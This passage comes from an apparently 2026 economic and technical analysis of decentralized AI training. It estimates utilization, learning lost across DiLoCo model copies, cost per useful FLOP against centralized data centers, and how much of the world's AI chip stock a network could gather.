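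4.2 × 51.6 billion ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 22%

Their own figure for the run's fastest stretch is 24.2%. It is probably higher than the 6 × N × D estimate because it includes attention, which that rule leaves out. The same arithmetic puts the H100 baseline at about 32%, which is ordinary for a cluster. Pluralis-8B was about half as efficient as INTELLECT-1's servers on their own, which reached 43.3%.

Pluralis's own machines in the first and last stages ran at 36–39% of their maximum speed, while the middle stages, where outside contributors worked, ran at 19–22%. Slow links explain only part of this gap. The last stage was the run's bottleneck, and Pluralis kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed so that departures would not slow the run. For each piece of work, a machine in the middle stages typically spent 139 milliseconds communicating and 276 milliseconds computing.

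Bandwidth above the 200 Mb/s minimum made no difference, but contributors with the longest network delays processed about 40% less than those with the shortest. Some of that difference may come from the hardware, since the machines with shorter delays more often used L40S data-center cards. Those cards processed 108 passages per minute on average, while the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated about 40% faster, processed 95. Adding up the maximum speeds of a mixed pool of chips can therefore overstate how much the pool will process.

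Covenant-72B did no better, even though it ran on data-center servers. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have a combined maximum of about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. During the 20-minute training periods, they performed about 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 24% of that maximum. They spent 94.5% of the time computing, which lowers the overall figure to 22%. The true figure was slightly lower because some participants used more than eight chips.

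About three in ten of Covenant-72B's updates also went unused. With that loss included, only about 15% of the participants' maximum computing power contributed to training the model.

### Why separate copies learn less

Between synchronizations, each copy trains on its own text, so the copies change in different ways. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) found that these changes were almost at right angles to one another. When M changes of equal length are at right angles, their average is 1/√M as long as each one, which is a quarter as long for 16 copies and a hundredth as long for 10,000.

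Much of what cancels out is noise, which is why the updates are averaged. But the cancellation also makes the shared model move less in each round unless the software compensates. The Google team averaged the lengths and directions of the updates separately, then combined them. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text benchmarks and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image benchmarks.

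Longer intervals between synchronizations give the copies more time to drift apart. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested DiLoCo with intervals of 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results. Among the other intervals, longer ones did more harm, but less so in larger models. Projects accept some of this harm because the chips spend less time waiting when intervals are long. In the same paper's simulation of DeepSeek v3, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took a link of about 390 Gb/s when the copies synchronized every 10 steps, and 72 Gb/s when they synchronized every 100.

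A project can also reduce idle time by not waiting for slow copies, but this can make the model worse. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained eight copies on two generations of Google chips that ran at different speeds. When every copy had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Merging updates as soon as any copy was ready raised this to 100%, but the text score fell from 54.4% to 51.4% and the image score from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short grace period, in which other copies could still add their updates, restored nearly all the lost quality without leaving chips idle.

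Compression does little harm up to a point. In another of the team's tests, rounding each number in an update from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B also used 2 bits, but it probably avoided such damage because participants carried most of what they left out of each update into later ones.

Failed exchanges also matter, because a copy that misses an average keeps its old values. In tests on a model with about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that learning suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. In Pluralis-8B, the copies typically drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved, which suggests that more frequent averaging might have helped.

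### Why very large batches stop helping

Each new copy adds its own text to every step, so the total batch grows with the number of copies. At first this helps, because averaging over four times as many examples halves the noise in the gradient, which lets training take fewer, larger steps. But once the gradient is accurate, adding more examples changes it little. The steps also cannot keep getting larger, because the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the amount of training text is fixed, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and eventually there are too few to train the model well.

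Covenant-72B shows how soon a run could reach this limit. Each participant processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so a full round of 20 participants made a batch of 7.9 million. With 1,000 participants each processing the same number of tokens, the batch would be 393 million tokens, six times as large as DeepSeek v3's, even though the model is much smaller. The run would use up its 1.1 trillion tokens in about 2,800 steps and synchronize only 93 times.

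The alternative is to give each copy less text per step. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows roughly with the number of copies to the power of 0.34. Eight copies should therefore use about twice the batch of one copy, so each gets a quarter as much text. If the rule held for 10,000 copies, the total batch would be only 23 times as large, and each copy would get about 1/440 as much text as a copy training alone. With so little text, each copy's gradients would be very noisy.

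DiLoCo copes with large batches better than standard training. In these experiments, standard training got worse so quickly as batches grew that even DiLoCo with eight copies eventually did better. A frontier run needs large batches to finish on time, so comparisons that let each method use its own best batch size may make DiLoCo look slightly worse than it would be in practice.

### How the loss changes with model size

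Charles and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of how much efficiency a run loses when it trains separate copies of a model. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with standard training and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They generally used 20 training tokens per parameter and tuned the settings separately for each combination of model size and training method. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four copies.

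The table gives the difference in loss (the model's error in predicting unseen text) between DiLoCo and standard training. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
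| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

(The study gives the four-copy figure for 4 billion parameters as 0.18%, but the losses it reports, 2.230 and 2.224, differ by 0.27%.)

A single copy trained with DiLoCo beats standard training because every 30 steps the method adds a second update that carries some momentum from earlier rounds. Companies can also use this method inside one data center, so comparing several copies with one isolates the effect of spreading a run. Four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model did about 0.5% worse than one.

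Training with two copies lost almost no compute in the larger models. Core Automation's November 2026 run fits this pattern. The company trained a model with about 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles apart, over a 25 Gb/s link. Its bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, was reportedly about 1% lower than with standard training using equal compute. This is encouraging for a company with two large sites, but most decentralized projects would need many more copies.

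With eight copies, the penalty shrank steadily as models grew, from 3.1% to 1.1%. It is tempting to conclude that it would vanish at frontier scale, but the four-copy results are a warning against this. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the smaller models for each method:

Standard training: loss ≈ 18.129 × N^−0.0953

Four copies: loss ≈ 19.762 × N^−0.0992

The curves cross at about 4 billion parameters and predict that four copies will be roughly 0.35% ahead of standard training at 10 billion, but in the actual run they were 0.3% behind. Better tuning of the largest models might have closed the gap, but so far the four-copy penalty has not shrunk further beyond about 2.4 billion parameters.

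### From one copy to 10,000

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a 1% higher loss on the curve for standard training is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute. Making up for it takes about 23% more compute.

Epoch AI used this study to estimate that going from one copy to eight costs 1.5 times the compute. Going from one copy to 10,000 means multiplying by eight about 4.4 times, and if each multiplication costs another factor of 1.5, the total is:

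1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

A run with 10,000 copies would then keep only a sixth of its learning. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the starting model. The next table converts the eight-copy losses into compute and extrapolates each result the same way.

| Parameters | Compute needed with 8 copies | Extrapolated to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.9 times | 17 times |
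| 335 million | 1.5 times | 7 times |
| 1.3 billion | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 2.4 billion | 1.25 times | 2.7 times |

By this calculation, Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 matches a model with 335 million parameters. If the calculation started from the largest model tested with eight copies, the estimate would fall from 6 to less than 3.

But even the lower estimate assumes that every eightfold increase in copies reduces effective compute by the same factor, and there is little reason to trust that assumption. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for how loss depends on model size and the number of copies. A simple power law, the kind of formula behind this extrapolation, was the worst at predicting results for a model size they had held back. Its average error was about 0.44%, more than the entire four-copy penalty at that size.

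The compute needed to close a given gap in loss can also increase with scale. Between 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the loss of standard training fell more slowly than the fitted curve predicts, so each further improvement took more compute. The four-copy penalty at 10 billion parameters is worth about 9% of extra compute when measured against that slower decline, rather than 6%.

Tests with more than eight copies are scarce. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with up to 16. The average text score was 54.4% with eight copies and 54.5% with 16, but the image score fell from 37.6% to 33.6%. They expect larger models and longer training to reduce the harm from using more copies, and they have some evidence that longer training helps. After 26 billion tokens, eight copies scored slightly below standard training on text (54.4% against 55.1%), but after 1.3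 trillion tokens they scored slightly above it (64.9% against 64.5%). Frontier runs are long, so this result supports lower estimates of the compute lost.

Ten thousand copies is still 625 times the largest number in that test. Covenant-72B combined up to 20 copies, but it had no matching single-cluster run to measure the lost compute against.

A project with 10,000 servers can train fewer than 10,000 copies of the model. Servers at the same site can train one copy together, and pipeline parallelism can divide a copy among several sites. Either approach reduces the loss of learning, but the first requires larger sites and the second requires more communication within each step. The loss is hardest to avoid when the machines are small and scattered.

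### What large clusters lose

Tightly coupled clusters also lose compute, because in ordinary training one failed chip can stop all the others. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. A cluster with ten times as many chips would have about ten times as many interruptions.

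Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is designed so that such a failure interrupts one group of chips instead of the whole run. Each group trains its own copy of the model, and a central program merges their updates without waiting for groups that have stopped.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated what share of a cluster's time would go into useful work if each chip caused one interruption per year. In the table below, an "elastic" system responds to a failure by removing the affected block of chips and continuing with the rest after a short pause.

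| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 copies | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 copies | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 copies | 99% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the post that announced the method, compares 27% useful time for conventional training with 88% for eight copies. This overstates the gain, because Google already uses elastic training, which would get 58% at 1.2 million chips. Eight copies would still get about 1.5 times as much useful time from the same chips, enough to cancel the learning loss that Epoch AI estimates for eight copies.

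The simulation also assumes about six times as many failures per chip as Meta's run had. That run was interrupted about once every 2,100 chip-days, or nearly six chip-years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 chips do in the simulation, and an elastic system would do useful work more than 80% of the time. The 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra would lose only a few percent of their time. Failures are a minor problem for today's largest runs, but they could become a serious one for runs with millions of chips.

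The leading companies can use the same methods, which limits how much these methods help decentralized projects catch up. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Douillard reports that it ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have. In a separate test with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight copies with simulated failures scored 69.8% on text and 58.6% on images, while standard training without failures scored 70.1% and 58.7%. A company can therefore protect a run from failures with almost no loss in quality, and its chips are also far more reliable than volunteers' machines.

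### Low, middle and high estimates for a frontier-scale run

The estimates below are for a run of 10^27 useful FLOP in 100 days on B200s. For comparison, a good single cluster would need about 147,000 chips, with a utilization of 35%, the top of Epoch AI's range for pretraining, and nothing lost to waiting or separate copies.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | 1,000 participants, open to anyone | 20 large clusters | 20 large clusters with very fast links |
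| Utilization | 24% | 30% | 35% |
| Time spent on work the run uses | 54% | 88% | 95% |
| Learning kept | 26% | 72% | 90% |
| Useful share of maximum speed | 3% | 19% | 30% |
| B200s needed | 1.5 million | 270,000 | 170,000 |
| Compared with a good cluster | 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

The utilization figures have the firmest basis. The low one is what Covenant-72B's chips reached while computing, the middle one is what Epoch AI assumes for a frontier data center, and the high one assumes each participant's cluster performs like a good standalone cluster. All three are realistic for current hardware, although nobody has measured them in a decentralized run of this size.

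The time figures combine measurements with calculation. The high estimate is close to what Covenant-72B achieved, but with a frontier-size model each cluster would need a connection of about 270 Gb/s to match it. The middle estimate assumes 100 Gb/s. In the low estimate, a central service combines the updates, so participants compute for about 14 minutes and wait for 4. It also assumes that the project discards three in ten updates, as Covenant-72B did.

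All three estimates extrapolate their figures for learning. The high estimate assumes that using 20 copies of a very large model reduces learning efficiency about as much as using four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model did. The middle estimate extends the eight-copy result for 2.4 billion parameters to 20 copies, and the low estimate extrapolates to 1,000 copies from Epoch AI's factor of 1.5. The learning figures account for most of the difference between the low and middle estimates. A controlled test with 50 or 100 copies of a large model would narrow the range more than any other experiment.

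The true figure could be lower than the low estimate. To make up for lost learning, a project must do more computation in the same 100 days. If it does this by adding chips and taking more steps, each round of computing gets shorter but exchanging updates takes as long as before, so the chips are idle for a larger share of the time. The effect is small with 20 clusters. But with 1,000 participants who keep only a quarter of their learning, the computing time per round would fall from 14 minutes to less than four, and the chips would be idle for more than half of every round.

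## Comparing the cost of useful compute with that in large data centers

A decentralized run needs more chips than a company's run of the same size, but it could still be cheaper if those chips cost little to use. To compare the two, divide the cost of an hour of hardware by the useful computation it delivers in that hour:

cost per useful FLOP = hourly cost ÷ (3,600 × maximum FLOP/s × utilization × learning kept)

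The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilization here covers the whole run, including the time chips spend waiting, so there is no separate term for waiting.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula without the learning term, which equals 1 in a single cluster. It assumes that H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and run at 15–35% utilization. At those values, 10^27 FLOP would cost between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion.

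The figures below are in dollars per 10^18 useful FLOP. A $1 increase in this rate adds $10 million to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run and $1 billion to the cost of a frontier-scale run.

### Four ways to pay for an hour of computing

Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, its top gaming card, at about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with a maximum draw of 575 watts. If the rest of the gaming PC draws 125 watts and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US households pay, an hour of training uses 12.6 cents of electricity.

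Someone who buys the card for training must also count its price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* gives a lowest price of $6,599 in mid-November 2026. Spread over four years of constant use, and assuming no resale value, that adds 18.8 cents an hour.

Renting is far more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a rental price of $9.52 an hour for the B200 on November 28, so an eight-GPU server costs about $76 an hour.

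For a company's own data center, Epoch AI supplied most of the figures in its 2025 design for a 10-gigawatt run. A rack of 72 chips costs $3 million, and buildings for 3.7 million chips cost $90 billion. Each chip then costs:

- $1.19 an hour for its share of the rack, over four years
- $0.19 for the building, over 15 years
- $0.22 for electricity, at 2.7 kilowatts and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour
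- $0.24 for staff and maintenance, assuming 5% of the rack's price each year

The total is $1.84. It leaves out the return that investors expect, which at 10% a year would add about 40 cents.

The table uses the utilization of outside contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B for the gaming card and the utilization reached in Covenant-72B for the rented server. It also applies the middle estimate for a run with 20 copies of the model, in which both decentralized cases keep 72% of their learning.

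| | Gaming card, electricity only | Gaming card, purchase included | Rented server with 8 B200s | Company's own data center, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | $0.13 | $0.31 | $76 | $1.84 |
| Maximum FLOP/s (16-bit) | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Utilization, including waiting | 20% | 20% | 22% | 35% |
| Learning kept | 72% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Cost per 10^18 useful FLOP | $1.16 | $2.90 | $7.40 | $0.58 |
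| Cost of a 10^25 FLOP run | $12 million | $29 million | $74 million | $6 million |
| Cost of a 10^27 FLOP run | $1.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $7.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

The company's data center is the cheapest of the four, at half the cost of a gaming card whose owner pays only for electricity. The 72% is also generous to gaming cards at frontier scale, because it assumes that a project could organize millions of them into about 20 copies of the model. (It may be slightly harsh on the 10^25 FLOP run, which could use fewer copies.)

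Rented servers cost almost 13 times as much as the company's own chips, mostly because of renting rather than decentralization. Renting at late-2026 prices instead of owning multiplies the cost by almost six, and spreading the run multiplies it by 2.2. A company that rented B200s at $9.52 an hour and ran them at 35% utilization in one cluster would still pay $3.4 billion for 10^27 FLOP.

### When idle hardware is nearly free

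Gensyn, a startup that builds networks for decentralized training, makes the optimistic case in *GPT@home*. It proposes to use the world's "vast supply of edge devices", such as laptops and gaming PCs, and expects the added competition to lower the cost of training. Much of this hardware sits unused for most of the day, and it needs no new buildings.

The saving on buildings is small, since they account for only a tenth of the company's hourly cost. The saving on chips is much larger. An owner who bought a card for games has already spent the money, so the only costs of training on it overnight are the extra electricity, some wear, and whatever the owner could have earned by using the card for something else.

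The cost of electricity alone often cancels the advantage. At the efficiency assumed above, training on a gaming PC costs less than the company's full cost only where electricity is below about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, half the price in the example. At 35 cents, electricity for a frontier-scale run would cost about $2.3 billion. But in cold weather, training costs almost nothing if the PC warms a room that its owner would otherwise heat with an electric heater. In summer, the same heat increases the electricity needed for air conditioning.

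Older cards cost more to run for the same amount of useful compute. An RTX 3090, from 2020, is about a third as fast as an RTX 5090, but a PC with one draws about two-thirds as much power. Its electricity would cost $2.30 per 10^18 useful FLOP, twice as much as the newer card's. This is a serious handicap for volunteer swarms, which would include many old machines. A frontier-scale run on RTX 5090s would use about 6.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 0.9 in the company's data center.

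The power argument is much weaker for rented chips, because electricity is a small part of the rent. An H100 is less than half as fast as a B200, but at EconoTimes' November price of $2.95 an hour, it was about 30% cheaper per FLOP. If both chips ran equally efficiently, a frontier-scale run would cost $5.2 billion on rented H100s, compared with $7.4 billion on rented B200s. However, H100s have less memory, so a large model would have to be split across more servers.

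### What else the hardware could earn

If someone else would pay to use a chip, its owner gives up that payment by lending it to a training run, so the chip is not really idle.

Demand for running finished models now gives even old chips an alternative use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable model with downloadable weights completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn, which sells data on compute prices, argues that this demand keeps older chips valuable after new ones arrive. Its own price series supports this. Rent for the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, as companies that could not get newer chips turned to old ones, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

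The skeptics' best point about idle data-center hardware is that its low price depends on low demand. If demand picks up halfway through a 100-day run, a project that relies on spare servers may lose them or have to pay the market rent.

The same reasoning applies to companies. A company that trains on its own chips gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so one could fairly value its run at the $3.4 billion market price instead of the $0.6 billion it spends. Gaming cards look better by that standard, because a project could pay up to about 37 cents an hour for an RTX 5090 before its useful compute became more expensive than that of a single cluster of rented B200s.

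Some owners ask for less than that. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, lists an RTX 5090 for as little as 13.8 cents an hour, barely more than its electricity costs in the example. At that price, 10^27 useful FLOP would cost $1.3 billion. This is the strongest evidence for the optimists' view of gaming cards, because it is a price somebody will accept rather than a guess about what volunteers might tolerate.

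The lowest listed prices are a poor guide to what a project would pay for thousands of chips that have to stay available for months. GPUTable's lowest H100 price is 15.8 cents an hour, about a nineteenth of EconoTimes' figure, and its lowest B200 price is $3.06, about a third. There are only a few offers this low, and some cheap offers are spot rentals, which the provider can take back at short notice.

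Advertised prices can also overstate what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, in an index that gives more weight to larger deals. The median advertised price was $3.53. The two series use different data, so the gap does not measure a bulk discount, but one would expect such a gap if large customers negotiate lower prices.

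### How much the efficiency estimate matters

The cost of a frontier-scale run differs greatly across the low, middle and high efficiency estimates. This comparison assumes every chip rents for $9.52 an hour for 100 days, so only the efficiency changes.

| | B200s needed | Rent for 10^27 useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 1,000 participants | 1.5 million | $34 billion |
| Middle: 20 large clusters | 270,000 | $6.2 billion |
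| High: 20 clusters with very fast links | 170,000 | $3.9 billion |
| One good cluster | 147,000 | $3.4 billion |

At the low estimate, a project could not plausibly negotiate a discount large enough to match the cost of a single cluster. At the high estimate, a decentralized run would cost only about 15% more, and slightly cheaper chips would close the gap.

The economic case for gaming cards is just as sensitive to the share of their learning they keep, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If they kept 26%, the low estimate, instead of 72%, electricity alone would cost $3.2 billion. To match the cost of a rented cluster, a project could then pay at most 13 cents an hour for an RTX 5090, down from 37 cents and just below GPUTable's lowest price.

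### What 2026 prices did to the optimists' case

Gensyn also argues that consumer hardware often does more computing per dollar than data-center chips. At its launch price of about $2,000, the RTX 5090 did offer roughly 1.75 times as much speed per dollar as one of the racks in Epoch AI's design. At $6,599, it offers about half as much as the rack, and still slightly less if the data-center company's cost includes the building.

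The rest of the consumer market has moved the same way. Data centers are buying so many memory chips that supply is tight, and graphics cards also need memory. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported that in early November neither company had a desktop with the card readily available and Amazon was selling one version of the card for $7,679.80.

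Cheaper cards are only a partial solution. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reports that the RTX 5080's price has doubled from $999 at launch. At that price, the card still offers nearly as much speed per dollar as the rack, but it has 16 GB of memory, and Pluralis-8B required 24 GB.

Higher card prices do not change the electricity-only case, because existing cards cost no more to run. But they make it harder for a volunteer swarm to grow, because fewer people will buy a suitable card. They may also make owners less willing to run their cards around the clock, since a replacement would cost three times what they paid.

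Prices have also risen for companies, and the $3 million rack price dates from 2025. If racks cost twice as much and maintenance rose in proportion, a company's cost would increase from $0.58 to about $1.04 per 10^18 useful FLOP, still slightly below the electricity cost for the gaming cards in the example.

The direction of rents was less clear at the end of 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose over the year while the prices AI companies charge their customers fell sharply. EconoTimes found B200 rents still rising in late November, but B300 rents fell 5.7% in the same week. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and brokers quoted in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say that some startups are quietly trying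 to rent out servers.

A surplus would help pooled rented clusters much more than volunteer swarms. If B200 rents fell by half, the cost of the rented-server case would drop from $7.4 billion to $3.7 billion. But a single-cluster run on rented chips would get the same discount, so decentralized projects would gain an advantage only if the cheap servers were scattered in lots too small to interest large customers. This could happen if many small startups were each trying to get rid of a few servers.

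### Why payments in tokens are not the cost

Networks such as Bittensor pay contributors in their own cryptocurrency, so a project can attract hardware without first raising the money to rent it. Gensyn notes that generous early rewards can bring in contributors before a network has many users.

The dollar value of the tokens a contributor receives may be far from the cost of the computing. If a contributor spends $100 on a server, the computing costs $100 whatever the tokens are worth. If they are worth $150, the contributor receives a $50 subsidy, which ultimately comes from people who buy the tokens or whose existing holdings lose value as new ones appear. If they are worth only $60, the contributor is subsidizing the run by $40, perhaps hoping that the price will rise.

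Covenant-72B's compute can be valued at rental prices without knowing what its participants earned. The run averaged 24.4 participants with eight B200s each over about 80 days, or roughly 375,000 chip-hours. Those hours would cost $3.6 million at EconoTimes' November rent, or $2.5 million at the $6.75 per chip-hour that Ornn reported for September. Rents were different when the run took place, so these figures estimate what it would cost to repeat, not what it originally cost. At the November rent and the same cost per FLOP, 10^25 FLOP would cost $74 million and 10^27 FLOP would cost $7.4 billion, before any allowance for lost learning.

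What participants earned depended on how many tokens they received and the price when they sold them, so the size of a payout does not show whether decentralized compute is expensive or cheap. Payment in tokens also adds a risk that ordinary rent lacks. If the token's price halves during a run, participants who rent their servers may start losing money and leave.

Gensyn also acknowledges the danger that a network could reward people for supplying hardware few customers want to use. The rewards then depend on new buyers of the token rather than revenue from the models.

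### The cost of checking and wasted work

A network that pays strangers must also pay to check their work. Gensyn notes that some participants cheated even in SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life and paid its volunteers nothing.

The simplest check is to have a second machine repeat each piece of work and compare the results. Repeating everything would double the cost, while repeating a random tenth would add 10%. Gensyn warns that comparing results is hard across different types of hardware, which can produce slightly different numbers from the same calculation. The software must then distinguish cheating from rounding differences.

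Covenant-72B used a method that takes less computation, testing whether a sample of updates reduced the model's error. If a validator tested every update on two pieces of text, each 1% as long as the text the participant trained on, it would run the model four times per update, once on each piece before applying the update and once after. Running a model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text, so these tests would add only about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

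Unused work costs far more than checking. About three in ten of Covenant-72B's updates went unused. If a frontier-scale project had to pay for the same share of unused updates, its rented-server cost would rise by 44%, from $7.4 billion to $10.7 billion. A network can refuse to pay for updates it does not use, but participants would then bear the loss and probably demand higher rewards for the rest.

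*The Real Limits of Distributed LLM Training* lists total training cost among the reasons to prefer centralized clusters. At late-2026 prices, decentralized training on rented servers does cost much more. Training on gaming cards also costs more under most assumptions, but cheap electricity or very low rental prices could reverse that if enough of the cards' compute still contributed to learning.

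### Costs outside the final run

A decentralized project might save money on research by copying published methods. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. At that ratio, a developer whose final run cost $0.6 billion would spend about $6 billion on research and development compute in total, close to the $7.4 billion that a decentralized project would pay in rent for its final run alone.

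This comparison favors the decentralized project, because a company's research also benefits its later models. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers can skip most of the research at two Chinese companies that were behind the frontier. The final run's share was higher at MiniMax, at 23%, but only 12% at Z.ai, which gives the idea little support.

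## Estimating how much hardware a network could gather

At the middle efficiency estimate, a decentralized run of 10^27 useful FLOP needs about 270,000 B200s for 100 days. One B200 has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so the run needs roughly 610,000 H100-equivalents, a common unit for counting AI hardware. The run would need about 390,000 H100-equivalents at the high efficiency estimate and 3.4 million at the low one.

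### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, counts chips in H100 equivalents. It divides each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips delivered. It covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not gaming cards. The total includes chips not yet installed. It also includes retired chips, but that makes little difference because most of the stock is less than two years old.

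In its December 2025 article on decentralized training, Epoch AI put the total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. (According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the number of individual chips shipped by then was also about 20 million. The match is a coincidence, since weak chips count for less than one H100 and strong ones for more.)

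A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2025 would have grown to about 42 million a year later. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million in July 2026. Neither total is a direct count, but 45 million is a reasonable round number for late 2026.

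A frontier-scale run at the middle efficiency estimate would need only 1.4% of that. Covenant-72B used far less, averaging about 195 B200s, or roughly 440 H100-equivalents.

### Owned, idle, willing and suitable

The 45 million figure measures how much hardware people and companies own. Much less hardware is idle, only some owners would be willing to contribute it, and not all of their machines would be suitable for the run.

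Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If their share has not changed, everyone else owns about 13 million H100-equivalents. New hardware also goes largely to a few buyers. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than three times what the decentralized run would need.

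Owners often rent their chips to somebody else, so Epoch AI also tracks who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
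| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. Epoch AI lists smaller AI developers, companies running models with downloadable weights, and systems for images, biology and recommendations among the likely users of the rest, so those chips should not be counted as spare. In mid-2025, for instance, Meta was probably using about half of its own AI chips to choose posts and advertisements.

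The December 2025 article suggested that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods. Later evidence makes that less likely. By May 2026, the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The brokers' reports of unsold servers in late 2026 are evidence of idle compute, but a server that is unsold for a few weeks may not be available for a 100-day run.

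xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee shows what can happen to a large block of hardware that its owner can do without. It has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of what the decentralized run would need. Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. A decentralized project would have to outbid customers like that.

Owners who can spare chips may not be willing to contribute them. A cloud company might rent out a few servers without asking what they are for but refuse to supply a tenth of a frontier run to an anonymous network. Governments could also influence the decision. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A project that wanted to avoid American jurisdiction would have access to only a little over a quarter of that compute.

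Some hardware is already hidden from the authorities. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, slightly more than the decentralized run would need. This is good evidence that hardware on such a scale can change hands without regulators being able to trace it, but it does little to show that anyone could pool it, because buyers who went to that much trouble presumably had their own uses for the chips.

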